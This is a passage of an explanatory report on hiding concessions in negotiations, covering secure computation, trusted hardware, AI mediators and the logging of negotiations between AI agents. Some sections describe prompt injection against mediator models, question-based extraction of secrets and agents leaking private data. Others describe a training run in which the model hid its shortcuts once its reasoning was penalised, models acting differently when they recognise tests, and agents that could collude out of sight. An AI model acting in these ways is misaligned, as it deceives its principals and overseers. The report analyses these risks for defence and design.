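or about 28 percent, although both could gain from a trade half the time. Most of the missed trades are small, so the parties still get about 84 percent of the possible gains. With a fixed price of 50, they would trade 25 percent of the time and get 75 percent of the gains, so the extra privacy of a fixed price comes at a cost.

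Exaggeration doesn't do much to hide the parties' limits either, because an opponent who knows the formula can work out that a buyer who offered 60 would have paid up to 77.5.

In theory, money from outside can make honesty worthwhile. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, added a bonus for settling to a game with simultaneous offers. When the bonus was large enough, an honest offer was the best choice whatever the other side did, but people still shaded their offers.

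Better encryption can't get around the theorem, because it holds even if nobody sees the sealed figures. But the theorem doesn't apply when both sides already know a particular deal would suit them. In the report's opening example, each side expects only 35 points from a fight, so, reputation aside, both know an even split is better and need only answer a yes-or-no question.

### Doing without the clerk

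Secure multiparty computation lets two parties work out a joint result without showing their private inputs to each other or anyone else. *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) traces the idea to the millionaires' problem, posed by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have.

A buyer and a seller could carry out the yes-or-no procedure with padlocks:

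1. The buyer makes two padlocks, one labelled "yes" and one labelled "no". It keeps a key only to the one that matches its own answer, and sends both padlocks to the seller, open.
2. The seller writes two notes. The "no" note always reads "no deal". The "yes" note reads "deal" if the seller's own answer is yes, and "no deal" if it isn't.
3. The seller locks each note in a box with the matching padlock and sends both boxes to the buyer.
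4. The buyer opens the one box it can and tells the seller what the note says.

A buyer that answered no can read only the note that is always "no deal", so it learns nothing about the seller. A buyer that answered yes reads the seller's real answer. The seller can't tell which key the buyer kept. In software, the padlocks are encryption keys, mathematically linked so that the buyer can't open both boxes. Cryptographers call this step oblivious transfer.

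Comparing two sealed figures takes many such steps. The parties write each figure in binary and split every digit into two random-looking pieces, one for each side. Their computers compare the figures using these pieces, and the parties combine only the pieces of the final answer.

The encryption has to rest on some assumption. *Private Two-Terminal Hypothesis Testing* (2020) cites a proof that two parties can't compute the yes-or-no result securely if each has only its own random numbers. Most systems rely on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a breakthrough could expose old sessions if someone had recorded them.

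This method replaces the clerk but reveals the same result. If the midpoint is 50, a party that entered 40 can still work out that the other entered 60, and vice versa. Either party can also still enter a false figure or ask for another run.

### Quitting after seeing the result

In the padlock procedure, the buyer learns the result first. If the result is "deal", the buyer can tell the seller "no deal" and still know that the seller was ready to yield, which the procedure was supposed to prevent.

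The cryptographer Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties who distrust each other cannot avoid some version of this problem when they toss a coin by exchanging messages. According to *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010), such a protocol can at best reduce the cheat's advantage to about 1/r, where r is the number of rounds, so a hundred rounds would still leave an advantage of about 1 percent.

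Cleve's result doesn't apply to every computation. The same paper notes that two parties can compute some functions with complete fairness. The yes-or-no procedure is one of these, although it needs a more elaborate protocol than the padlocks. Designers may be tempted by simpler protocols that let a party quit early, which *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) describes as typically much easier to build.

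Even if both sides learn the result at the same time, either could refuse to honor the deal. The computation could produce a signed contract instead of an announcement, but then the party that received its copy first could quit before the other got one. A third party could hold a deposit from each side and, if one side quit, give its deposit to the other. This would bring back an intermediary, though one that never sees the offers.

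### Negotiating inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs known code on data the machine's owner cannot read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The parties check this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending the program any secrets.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, use this hardware to address an old problem for inventors. Investors won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, but once they see it, they may take it without paying. In the proposed scheme, the inventor's AI agent shows the whole invention to the investor's agent inside the sealed hardware, and the two bargain over a price. The program releases the invention and the payment if both accept, and deletes the session if either refuses. If an invention is worth 100 with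 the investor's help and 40 without it, the model predicts a price of 70, which leaves each side 30 better off than with no deal.

The same arrangement could help with a reputational deadlock. Two agents could discuss any number of compromises, and if they failed to agree, nobody outside would know what either had been willing to concede. The agents' own principals would not know either, so they would have trouble checking how their agents had bargained.

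Free discussion is the main advantage of this approach over cryptographic proofs, which confirm only facts someone thought to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues point out that a buyer who wants a forklift and sees proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds might end up with an elephant. An agent that can examine the item wouldn't make that mistake.

Agents make other mistakes, such as paying too much. The scheme limits the damage by giving the buyer's agent a maximum budget and letting the seller's agent reject low offers. In one calculation, the budget let the buyer tolerate errors one and a half times as large before the buyer stopped gaining on average.

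The hardware is also imperfect. Attackers have extracted secrets from such chips, and whoever controls the machine can switch it off. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that stealing it would require a certain number of them to collude. Suppose an attempted theft has a 20 percent chance of being detected at each provider involved, and a provider loses $1 million if caught. A single provider would be tempted by any secret worth more than $250,000. If three had to collude and split the proceeds, the secret would be safe as long as it was worth less than about $2.9 million. Knowing that a government is willing to give up territory could easily be worth more than that to its rivals.

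### Do AI agents trust the hardware?

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about an invention. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that the talks were not in sealed hardware, and 0.45 when they were told that they were. When a tool also reported a valid attestation, the average barely changed, at 0.47. When the tool reported that the attestation had failed, the average fell to 0.09.

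The models therefore responded strongly to a warning but not, on average, to proof of safety. Individual models differed widely, however. A valid attestation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but made GPT-4o disclose much less. The jump from 0.30 to 0.45 is also worrying, because an opponent could make the same claim falsely.

Disclosure is an imperfect measure of trust, since a careful seller might withhold something in its first answer no matter how safe the channel is. But Bottazzi and Park found a similar result in the board game Diplomacy, where players make and break alliances. AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under these confidentiality rules than when they negotiated normally. One remedy would be to have ordinary software check the attestation and start the negotiation only if it is valid, so that the language model doesn't have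 to judge the evidence.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

Sometimes a party could reach a settlement by proving how strong it is, but the proof would also expose a weakness. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the example of a country that could let its rival's inspectors see its army, but they would also see its weak point.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The rival proposes how to divide territory worth 100 points. A strong country expects 50 points from a war and a weak one expects 20. The rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the country is strong, and it expects only 30 points from a war with a strong country. If it offers 20, only a weak country accepts, so the rival gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 points on average. If it offers 50, it gets only 50. It therefore offers 20, and a strong country fights.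 The country could prove its strength by admitting the inspectors, and the rival would then offer 50. But the rival would also attack the weak point. If that took away 15 points, the country would be left with 35, so it does better by fighting.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having programs act for both sides. The country's program reveals the information only if the rival's program is committed to offering, say, 55 points and not exploiting the weak point. A strong country then gets 55 points instead of 50, and its rival gets 45 instead of 30.

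The difficulty is that each program's decision depends on the other's. One solution is for programs to cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but then a trivial difference in the code would prevent a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead have each program simulate the other and cooperate if the other does. To stop the simulations from going on forever, each program occasionally cooperates without checking, which leaves a small risk that an opponent will exploit that cooperation.

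Conditional revelation can also get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that parties can lie about their limits. If two programs could prove their limits to each other, they could split the difference whenever a trade would benefit both. But a program can prove only what its principal told it. A principal who would accept 40 could tell its agent that the limit is 50, and the agent would prove that false figure in good faith. The method is more promising for facts that exist outside the negotiation, such as the size of an army or the money in an account. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the transparency and the ability to commit that the scheme needs.

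### What people can still see

All of these methods protect a party whose offer fails. If an offer succeeds, people will often see the result, such as a missile base closing or a strike ending.

In the opening example, an even split that everyone can see leaves each side worse off than a fight. So if a program secretly asks each side whether it would accept that public split, both say no, however well the program protects their answers.

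The procedure may still reduce the penalty somewhat, because nobody can tell which side was ready to give way first. If each side's penalty fell from 20 points to 15, an even split would be as good as a fight. But the procedure may help less when a party wants to look tough to future opponents. Gertner and Miller expect escrows to be less useful when a defendant is trying to deter other lawsuits.

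Keeping the terms confidential as well would help more, especially if the concession is a payment that outsiders can't see. But observers can learn from a pattern of settlements without seeing the terms. If a company's agent settles nine disputes out of ten within an hour, future opponents will expect it to settle with them too.

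## Can an AI system serve as the trusted intermediary?

Sealed-offer software can only compare answers to questions written in advance. A large language model can do more of a human mediator's job. It can interview each side in private, propose terms that neither side listed, and draft the agreement. This should be most useful for package deals, where the hard part is often finding something that one side wants and the other can easily give up. But each side would have to trust the model with how far it would go to settle, which is the secret it most wants to keep.

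### Improving a deal after the parties agree

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people in the United States to bargain in pairs over a fictional web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake, and a small business owner wanted it. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 based on how good the final agreement was for them. Partners did not compete for the bonus.

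For some pairs, the agreement they reached was final. For the others, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had access to their agreement and negotiation transcript, but not to their private circumstances unless they chose to reveal them. The model then used both interviews to write a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both sides accepted it.

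Of the 75 pairs offered a new agreement, 65 (87 percent) adopted it. In nine pairs only one member accepted, and in one pair both refused. Participants in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for the others. They also thought their agreements were fairer.

The model did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms about when and how the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the pairs had included anything besides a price in their own agreements. The interviews also helped to rule out bad ideas. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, more than any other subject, but only 29 people clearly wanted it.

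Howard Raiffa, a scholar of negotiation, proposed this procedure in 1985 as a "post-settlement settlement". Earlier software had little success with it. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal. That program used preferences people had entered before bargaining, and they had to reopen talks with each other to change anything. With the language model, people gave their preferences after bargaining and only had to accept or reject the new text it wrote.

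Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview itself, since the other pairs had no equivalent. The bigger limitation for reputational deadlocks is that every pair had already settled. Nobody had to retreat from a public demand, and anyone who refused the new proposal still had a deal. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model can bring about a settlement between parties who would otherwise fight.

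### Why people disclose more once the price is fixed

Suppose the buyer needs the domain within a week for a product launch. If the seller learns this while they are still haggling, he can hold out for $3,500. The deadline is much safer to reveal once they have agreed on $2,500. The model can then propose a transfer within two days at the same price, and the seller can accept or keep the original deal. He can't use the deadline to demand more, because there is no further round of bargaining.

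Yang and Nyarko cite a 2020 auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like best, and in some cases it was also the cheapest for the supplier. Competition could push down the price if they revealed this before the auction, so they could keep the savings by waiting until they had won. Before the auction, 42 percent of bidders recommended the location, while 94 percent of winners did so afterwards.

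Disclosure is less safe if the two sides will bargain again, because the seller can guess from a proposal for a quick transfer that the buyer was in a hurry. People who expect a second stage may also hold back in the first, as some bargainers delay concessions when they expect a mediator.

In a reputational deadlock, the parties have no agreement to fall back on, so each still has reason to hide its willingness to concede. They might get some of the protection an existing agreement would give by first signing something small that embarrasses neither side, such as a ceasefire along existing lines, and agreeing that it will stand unless both accept the mediator's replacement. This works only if the ceasefire would hold after one side rejected the replacement. If either side could easily go back to fighting, it could still exploit what it had learned about the other's willingness to concede.

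### Disputes that are still open

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) came closer to testing a deadlock. Each of 164 people played an online seller, and a language model played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two had posted bad reviews of each other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and who should apologize.

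The dispute ended without a settlement in 47 percent of cases with an AI mediator, 54 percent with no mediator and 58 percent with an untrained human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a real gap of seven percentage points would take about 800 disputes in each group, and these groups had 50 to 59. The AI mediator did suggest trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators, and sellers expressed less negative emotion after it intervened. But it addressed both sides in a shared chat, so the experiment didn't test what a mediator can do by hearing each side in private.

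Private interviews can make people less willing to concede if the model is too agreeable. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates by talking to either an AI system or a professional mediator. The AI system was better at inferring what the students wanted, but 37 percent of its messages affirmed what they had said, compared with 19 percent of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI system came to see the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a professional saw them as less important. The sample is small, but repeatedly telling each side that its position is reasonable could well have this effect. New instructions cut the AI system's affirmation rate to 17 percent, so the fault may be fairly easy to correct.

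### The Habermas Machine

An earlier system for finding agreement is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Google DeepMind researchers introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then simulates a ranked-choice election among the drafts. The members criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it.

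In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators in 56 percent of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

The members never talk to one another directly, so nobody has to be seen giving way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest that this may make people more open about what they think. They also report that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the members criticized the first statement. In a negotiation, a similar tendency would reward whichever side complained more. The experiments also provide little evidence about major concessions, because endorsing a statement about the voting age doesn't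 require anyone to give up land or money.

Later work has criticized the system's goal and tried to extend the system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's objection that public deliberation should not aim at consensus. That objection matters less for negotiators, who need an agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people using such systems must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and has AI representatives deliberate for them instead. This is closer to AI agents negotiating for their principals.

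### Using a model as a trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a model handle secrets that the parties won't show each other. The parties first agree on the model, its exact instructions, the kind of input it will accept and the outputs it may give. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The system around it must control every route by which information could leave.

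For example, two research groups may want to know whether they are working on the same problem without describing their projects to each other. Each gives the model its private notes, and the model can answer only yes or no. Secure multiparty computation is poorly suited to this because nobody can write a precise formula for "the same problem". In a reputational deadlock, each side could explain in ordinary language what it could accept and what it could not be seen to accept. The model would then report only whether any settlement was acceptable to both.

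The drawback is a weaker guarantee. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol protects its inputs, given certain mathematical assumptions. With an AI intermediary, both privacy and accuracy depend on how the model behaves, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard answer to who should run it. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a graph-coloring puzzle, it was right only 35 percent of the time. Current models are much stronger, but the result still supports leaving exact calculations to ordinary code.

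Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version of this idea with small open models running in trusted hardware. In one test, the model was supposed to answer questions about a private document without revealing certain details, such as names. Without further protection, hostile questions extracted secrets in 59 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the model. The hardware kept outsiders from reading the model's memory, but it couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. Duddu and He reduced the rate to between 1 and 3 percent by training the models to resist such questions and adding a second model to check and rewrite the answers.

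If each answer has an independent 3 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak in 20 answers is about 46 percent, so a mediator should limit how many questions each side can ask. A willingness to concede is also harder to protect than a name, because the terms of a draft can reveal it without mentioning it. A yes or no on whether a settlement is possible reveals much less than a page of proposed text, so the model should release a draft only after it has found that the answer is yes.

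### How software compares with a human mediator

A program's rules can be public, and trusted hardware can confirm that the program running is the one both sides approved. The program can also be committed in advance to walking away, but the computer mediator in Casella's experiment had this commitment and did not increase peace.

A language model told to walk away might still make another proposal if one side persuades it to. It would be safer to have ordinary code count the proposals and end the session, and to use the model only for interviewing and drafting.

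A language model acting as mediator can be deceived, as a human can, but it may also mistake part of one side's statement for an instruction. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that participants could use specially written text to skew the statements that consensus-writing models produced, although defenses substantially reduced the problem. Publishing the mediator's rules makes this manipulation easier, because each side can test statements on a copy of the mediator until it finds the wording that gets the best terms. Keeping the model private would make this testing harder, but it would also make it harder for the parties to check that the mediator is fair. They could instead let a few experts whom both sides trust inspect it.

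Leaks are another risk. In *MAGPIE* (2025), AI agents disclosed private information while negotiating, even when their instructions listed what to keep secret. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that checking only the final outputs of multi-agent systems misses most privacy violations, because many occur in messages between the agents. A mediator that uses one agent to interview and another to draft would need checks on the messages between them.

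Nobody knows how well an AI mediator can provide political cover. Tessler and colleagues report that participants saw the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators, which should help a leader who wants to point to a neutral source. But they also warn that people sometimes reject an algorithm's results even when those results are better. The experiments recorded only the participants' views, not those of outsiders.

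### A mediator with a stake in the price

The company that runs a mediator may gain more from some settlements than from others. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, studies an agent who earns a percentage of the sale price and so, like the seller, wants a high price. The agent proposes a price, and the sale goes through only if both buyer and seller accept. Yamaguchi finds that if the commission is small enough, even this biased agent can increase the two sides' total expected gains compared with letting the seller name the price.

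A simplified example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. A seller values an item at 10. The buyer values it at 100 with a probability of 36 percent and otherwise at 40. If the seller asks for 100, the average profit is

0.36 × (100 − 10) = 32.4.

Asking for 40 brings a certain profit of 30, while asking for 100 brings an average profit of 0.36 × 90 = 32.4, so the seller asks for 100 and usually fails to sell. The agent's commission depends on the sale price, not on the seller's profit. Asking for 100 brings in 0.36 × 100 = 36 on average, while asking for 40 always brings in 40. The agent therefore proposes 40, and the item always sells.

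In Yamaguchi's full model, the agent also doesn't know how much the seller values the item, so it may propose a price the seller will refuse. This makes sellers less tempted to exaggerate what the item is worth to them. But if the commission is too large, the agent always proposes the high price when a sale could benefit both sides, and the advantage disappears.

An unbiased intermediary always does better in this model, whereas Kydd found that only a biased mediator could reduce the risk of war. The results probably differ because Kydd's mediator gives a warning that works only if the parties believe it, while Yamaguchi's proposes a price that each side can judge for itself.

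An AI company could remove the most obvious bias by charging both sides the same flat fee, whether or not they settle. A fee paid only for successful deals would give the company a reason to keep the mediator from ever ending the talks. Even with a flat fee, the company might favor a corporation that brings it thousands of disputes over an opponent that appears only once. The parties could test for this by giving the mediator the same invented dispute twice, with the two sides' names swapped the second time. If the terms offered to each position changed with the name attached to it, by more than random variation, the mediator would be favoring one side. This test is much harder to run on a human mediator, who would remember the first case.

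### When everyone uses the same model

If the mediator shares a model with only one of the negotiating agents, it may favor that side. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well AI agents had handled customer complaints. Each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for the same bias in a different task and found none, so the bias may depend on the task or the models.

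If both negotiators and the mediator use the same model, this bias gives neither side an advantage, but there are other problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. A mediator that uses the negotiators' model is therefore less likely to notice a bad clause that both sides missed. Each side could also run its own copy of the model with different instructions to estimate what the other side would accept, which would make a sealed limit easier to guess.

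Agents may behave differently when they know they are using the same model as their counterpart. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that telling models they were playing against themselves, instead of "another AI agent", significantly changed how much they cooperated. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similar they were to the other player could lead them to cooperate, though the effect varied widely between models. More cooperation might help break a deadlock, but an agent may also concede something to its copy that its principal wanted to keep.

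Copies of a model also have trouble when only one should yield. According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies tend to do well in games where both should make the same choice, but often fail where they need to make different ones. If they have the same information and reason the same way, both may hold out or both may give way. A mediator can solve this with a coin toss, as long as ordinary code makes the toss and both agents have agreed in advance to accept the result.

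## How much of a negotiation between AI agents should people see?

A company whose AI agent settles a dispute in secret may discover months later that the agent gave up a warranty the company needed. Secret channels, filtered messages and sealed offers protect a party by hiding what it was ready to concede. But the company needs that information to judge its agent, and a regulator may need it to check whether two agents made a deal that harmed someone else.

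### Who can safely know

An agent has reason to hide a concession from opponents and future rivals, but usually not from its own principal. A company that told its agent to accept anything above 45 points has no reason to punish it for accepting 50.

Kennedy could not tell American voters about the missile trade without telling everyone else. An AI agent's principal is often a single person or company that can read the whole negotiation log in private, so the agent can hide a concession from rivals without hiding it from its principal. This is harder when the principal is a large group. A union can't send the log to 40,000 members and expect the employer never to see it, though it could show the log to a small elected committee.

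The agent's developer may also have access to the logs. If it trains later models on them, one customer's concessions could influence agents that bargain against that customer. A customer that wants to keep its concessions secret from rivals therefore has to control what the developer does with the logs.

### Why representatives posture in public

In *Open-door or closed-door?*, the political scientist David Stasavage uses a game-theoretic model to compare public and private bargaining. Public talks make it easier for constituents to hold their representatives to account, but they also give representatives a reason to prove their loyalty by taking tough positions, which makes deadlock more likely.

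Here is an example with invented numbers. A representative can accept a settlement worth 50 points to the constituents, or hold out for 70 with a 30 percent chance of getting it. If the talks fail, the constituents get 35, so holding out is worth

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 35 = 45.5.

A loyal representative accepts the 50 points in private but holds out in public, because constituents may take accepting as a sign of disloyalty. However, a disloyal representative negotiating in private could accept 38 in return for a personal favor, and constituents who saw only the result would not know that 50 had been available. If one representative in five is disloyal, private talks bring constituents 47.6 points on average, compared with 45.5 from public talks. If two in five are disloyal, private talks bring only 45.2.

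Representatives may posture even when only their own principals can watch. Fingleton and Raith's *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models principals who don't know how well their negotiators judge what the other side wants. In the model, less skilled negotiators try to seem more skilled by bargaining more aggressively when their principals can watch the talks than when their principals see only the outcome.

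Although an AI agent has no job to lose, the company that sells it could lose customers who read the logs and dislike seeing concessions. To keep them, the company may train its agent to hold out when settling would serve them better. Customers can discourage this by judging an agent on its results over many negotiations instead of on single concessions.

Disloyalty should be easier to detect in an AI agent than in a person. The log can include every offer, and the principal can rerun the agent to see what else it would have accepted. The principal can also test the agent on invented disputes, which reveal no real concessions, although a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. So far, carelessness looks like the more common problem, since agents in the bargaining studies often conceded more than necessary. A principal who knew only that the agent had reached a deal would miss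 either problem.

### Four ways to keep a record

| Arrangement | What rivals see | What the principal sees | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log | Every message | Every message | Every message |
| Log for the principal only | Any public terms | Every message | What the principal hands over |
| Sealed log | Any public terms, and the messages if the log is later published | The deal, and the messages once the log is open | The messages once the log is open |
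| Proof that the agents kept the rules | Any public terms, and perhaps the proof | The deal and the proof | The proof |

A public log does not reduce the reputational penalty. In the opening example, the two sides can settle only if their combined penalty falls from 40 points to 30. Suppose each side's penalty of 20 comes from disputes spread evenly over the next five years, or 4 points a year. If the terms stay confidential and the log becomes public after T years, the combined penalty falls to 40 − 8T. The log therefore has to stay sealed for at least 1.25 years, or fifteen months, for a settlement to be possible.

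An auditor can detect frequent violations by opening a few sealed logs. If an agent breaks its instructions in 5 percent of 10,000 negotiations, an auditor who opens 60 logs at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, while 99.4 percent of the logs stay sealed. This random check would almost certainly miss a single disastrous concession, so the principal should review the largest deals itself.

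A sealed log is useful only if nobody can rewrite it. When the talks end, a program can compute a short code from the log, called a fingerprint, and give it to both sides. Changing even one word of the log would produce a different fingerprint, so anyone who later opens the log can check it against the original code. The fingerprint can't show that the log was complete, because the agents may have exchanged other messages elsewhere.

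Cryptographers can also prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. An agent could prove that it never went below its principal's limit without showing the limit or any of its offers. Of the four arrangements, this one reveals the least, but it can't easily show whether the agent got enough in return for the warranty.

### Checking messages as they pass

Many agents exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google announced in April 2025. They reach tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Neither standard has rules for bargaining. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a program that sits between two agents and checks each message against written rules before delivering it. The program returns messages that break a rule, such as an offer made after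 the deadline, and logs everything.

Under one of these rules, an agent that makes its offer worse for itself two turns in a row must give a reason. The program also flags any offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, because the agent may be confused. This should help a principal catch an agent that gives too much away, but it also marks the agent's concessions in the log, which would be very useful to a rival.

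In auctions, the rules keep each bid hidden from the other bidders until bidding closes. Each bidder sends the auctioneer its bid with a fingerprint that prevents the bidder from changing the bid later. The auctioneer sees the bids, and so does the checking program, since it has to read every message. The parties therefore have to trust whoever runs that program as much as they would trust a human mediator.

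Albayaydh and Zhao tested the scheme on two of Meta's Llama models, running each condition 30 times. Pairs of agents divided two goods that they valued differently. With written rules, every pair reached agreement. Adding the checks made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average joint value, which went from 75.8 to 78.2 percent of the maximum for the smaller model and from 83.5 to 82.8 percent for the larger one. Splitting both goods evenly would have achieved 75 percent.

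The auction results show why a principal may need to see more than the outcome. With both models, the item always went to the bidder that valued it most. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so each agent's best policy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. The larger model's winning bid matched that value in all 30 auctions, but the smaller model's did in only one. Its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90, and with a bid of 100 it could have paid more than the item was worth.

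The checks work only for rules that someone can write down precisely. An agent can still manipulate its opponent with messages that follow every rule.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. High-risk AI systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Providers must also let the authorities see the logs during an inquiry, according to datenschutz notizen.

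None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Most negotiating agents will probably fall outside these rules. An agent that negotiates the price of office supplies is not high-risk, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. But its high-risk list includes systems that make decisions about terms of employment and some that help to settle disputes outside court, and these could include AI mediators. The Act requires high-risk systems to log relevant events, but it does not specifically mention offers or concessions.

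The Act also doesn't require anyone to publish the logs. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can demand access, appoint independent auditors and order a company to keep its data. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. But it shares its monitoring results with national authorities, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

A sealed log that an auditor can open would therefore fit the law, but sealed hardware that erases a session when talks fail might not if the system is high-risk. The six-month minimum is also too short for the fifteen-month delay in the example above, because a company could legally delete its logs before anyone opened them.

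### When people punish what they read

A record can become less informative if people punish what they find in it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. In the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

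A company could make the same mistake by training a negotiating agent not to write that it was giving way. The agent might keep conceding but stop explaining why. The finding comes from a single training run that didn't involve bargaining, so the effect could be larger or smaller in negotiations. The offers would still be in the log as long as the agents had no other way to communicate. A principal can therefore hold an agent accountable for its offers without scoring its written reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

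### The case for openness

People outside a negotiation can lose from a deal that suits both sides. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade disputes at the WTO, argues that private talks let governments strike deals that disadvantage others. A country could settle a complaint about its beef tariffs by buying more beef from the country that complained and less from everyone else. The other exporters can't object to terms they never see, and letting each government read its own negotiator's log doesn't help them.

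Agranov and Tergiman found something similar in an experiment described in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*. When participants had to compete for favors from those in power, they used private messages to make back-room deals. When all communication had to be public, participants competed less and outcomes were more equal.

The argument is stronger for AI agents because one model may negotiate for thousands of customers. Suppose a model concedes 2 percent too much whenever its opponent runs on the same model. A customer would probably never notice this in its own logs, but someone comparing 10,000 logs from different customers would. Agents that can exchange messages nobody else reads might also coordinate against the people they are supposed to serve.

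Openness could make conceding less damaging in the long run. When parties hide their concessions, other people see mostly refusals and may conclude that firm parties never yield, as many Americans did after the missile crisis. In the earlier mediator example, 80 percent of weak parties but only 20 percent of firm ones would concede unprompted, so a concession raised a rival's estimate that a party was weak from 50 to 80 percent. If 60 percent of firm parties conceded, and rivals could see this in public logs, the estimate would rise only to 80/(80 + 60), or about 57 percent. But rivals would still put the chance of weakness at 80 percent for the first firm parties to concede openly.

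### The case for confidentiality

Outsiders also suffer when talks fail. Passengers stranded by a rail strike gain little from reading how the negotiations broke down. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* itself cites evidence that governments are more likely to settle behind closed doors. Public logs might therefore prevent some unfair deals only because the parties reach no deal at all.

An AI agent's log can also reveal much more than the minutes of a meeting, including the limit its principal set and the agent's reasons for each offer. A rival with access to the same model could use the log to build a close copy of the agent and practice against it. Tactics that worked might also work against every other principal whose agent uses that model with similar instructions. A leak is therefore more dangerous when the model is widely used, although wide use also makes the model's flaws worth exposing.

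Compulsory openness would also be hard to enforce. Participants in Agranov and Tergiman's experiment could communicate only through the channels provided, but two companies could let their agents bargain elsewhere and then stage a short negotiation for the public log. The public would believe this false log and so be worse informed than if it had none.

An auditor who can compare many companies' logs could protect outsiders without showing rivals anything. So for disputes between companies, giving each principal a full log and an auditor a sample is more attractive than making the log public. A government has a harder choice because its voters are its principals, and it can't inform them without informing its rivals. It could show the log to a committee of legislators immediately and publish it after a fixed delay. But opposition legislators on the committee might gain from leaking a concession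 before the next election.
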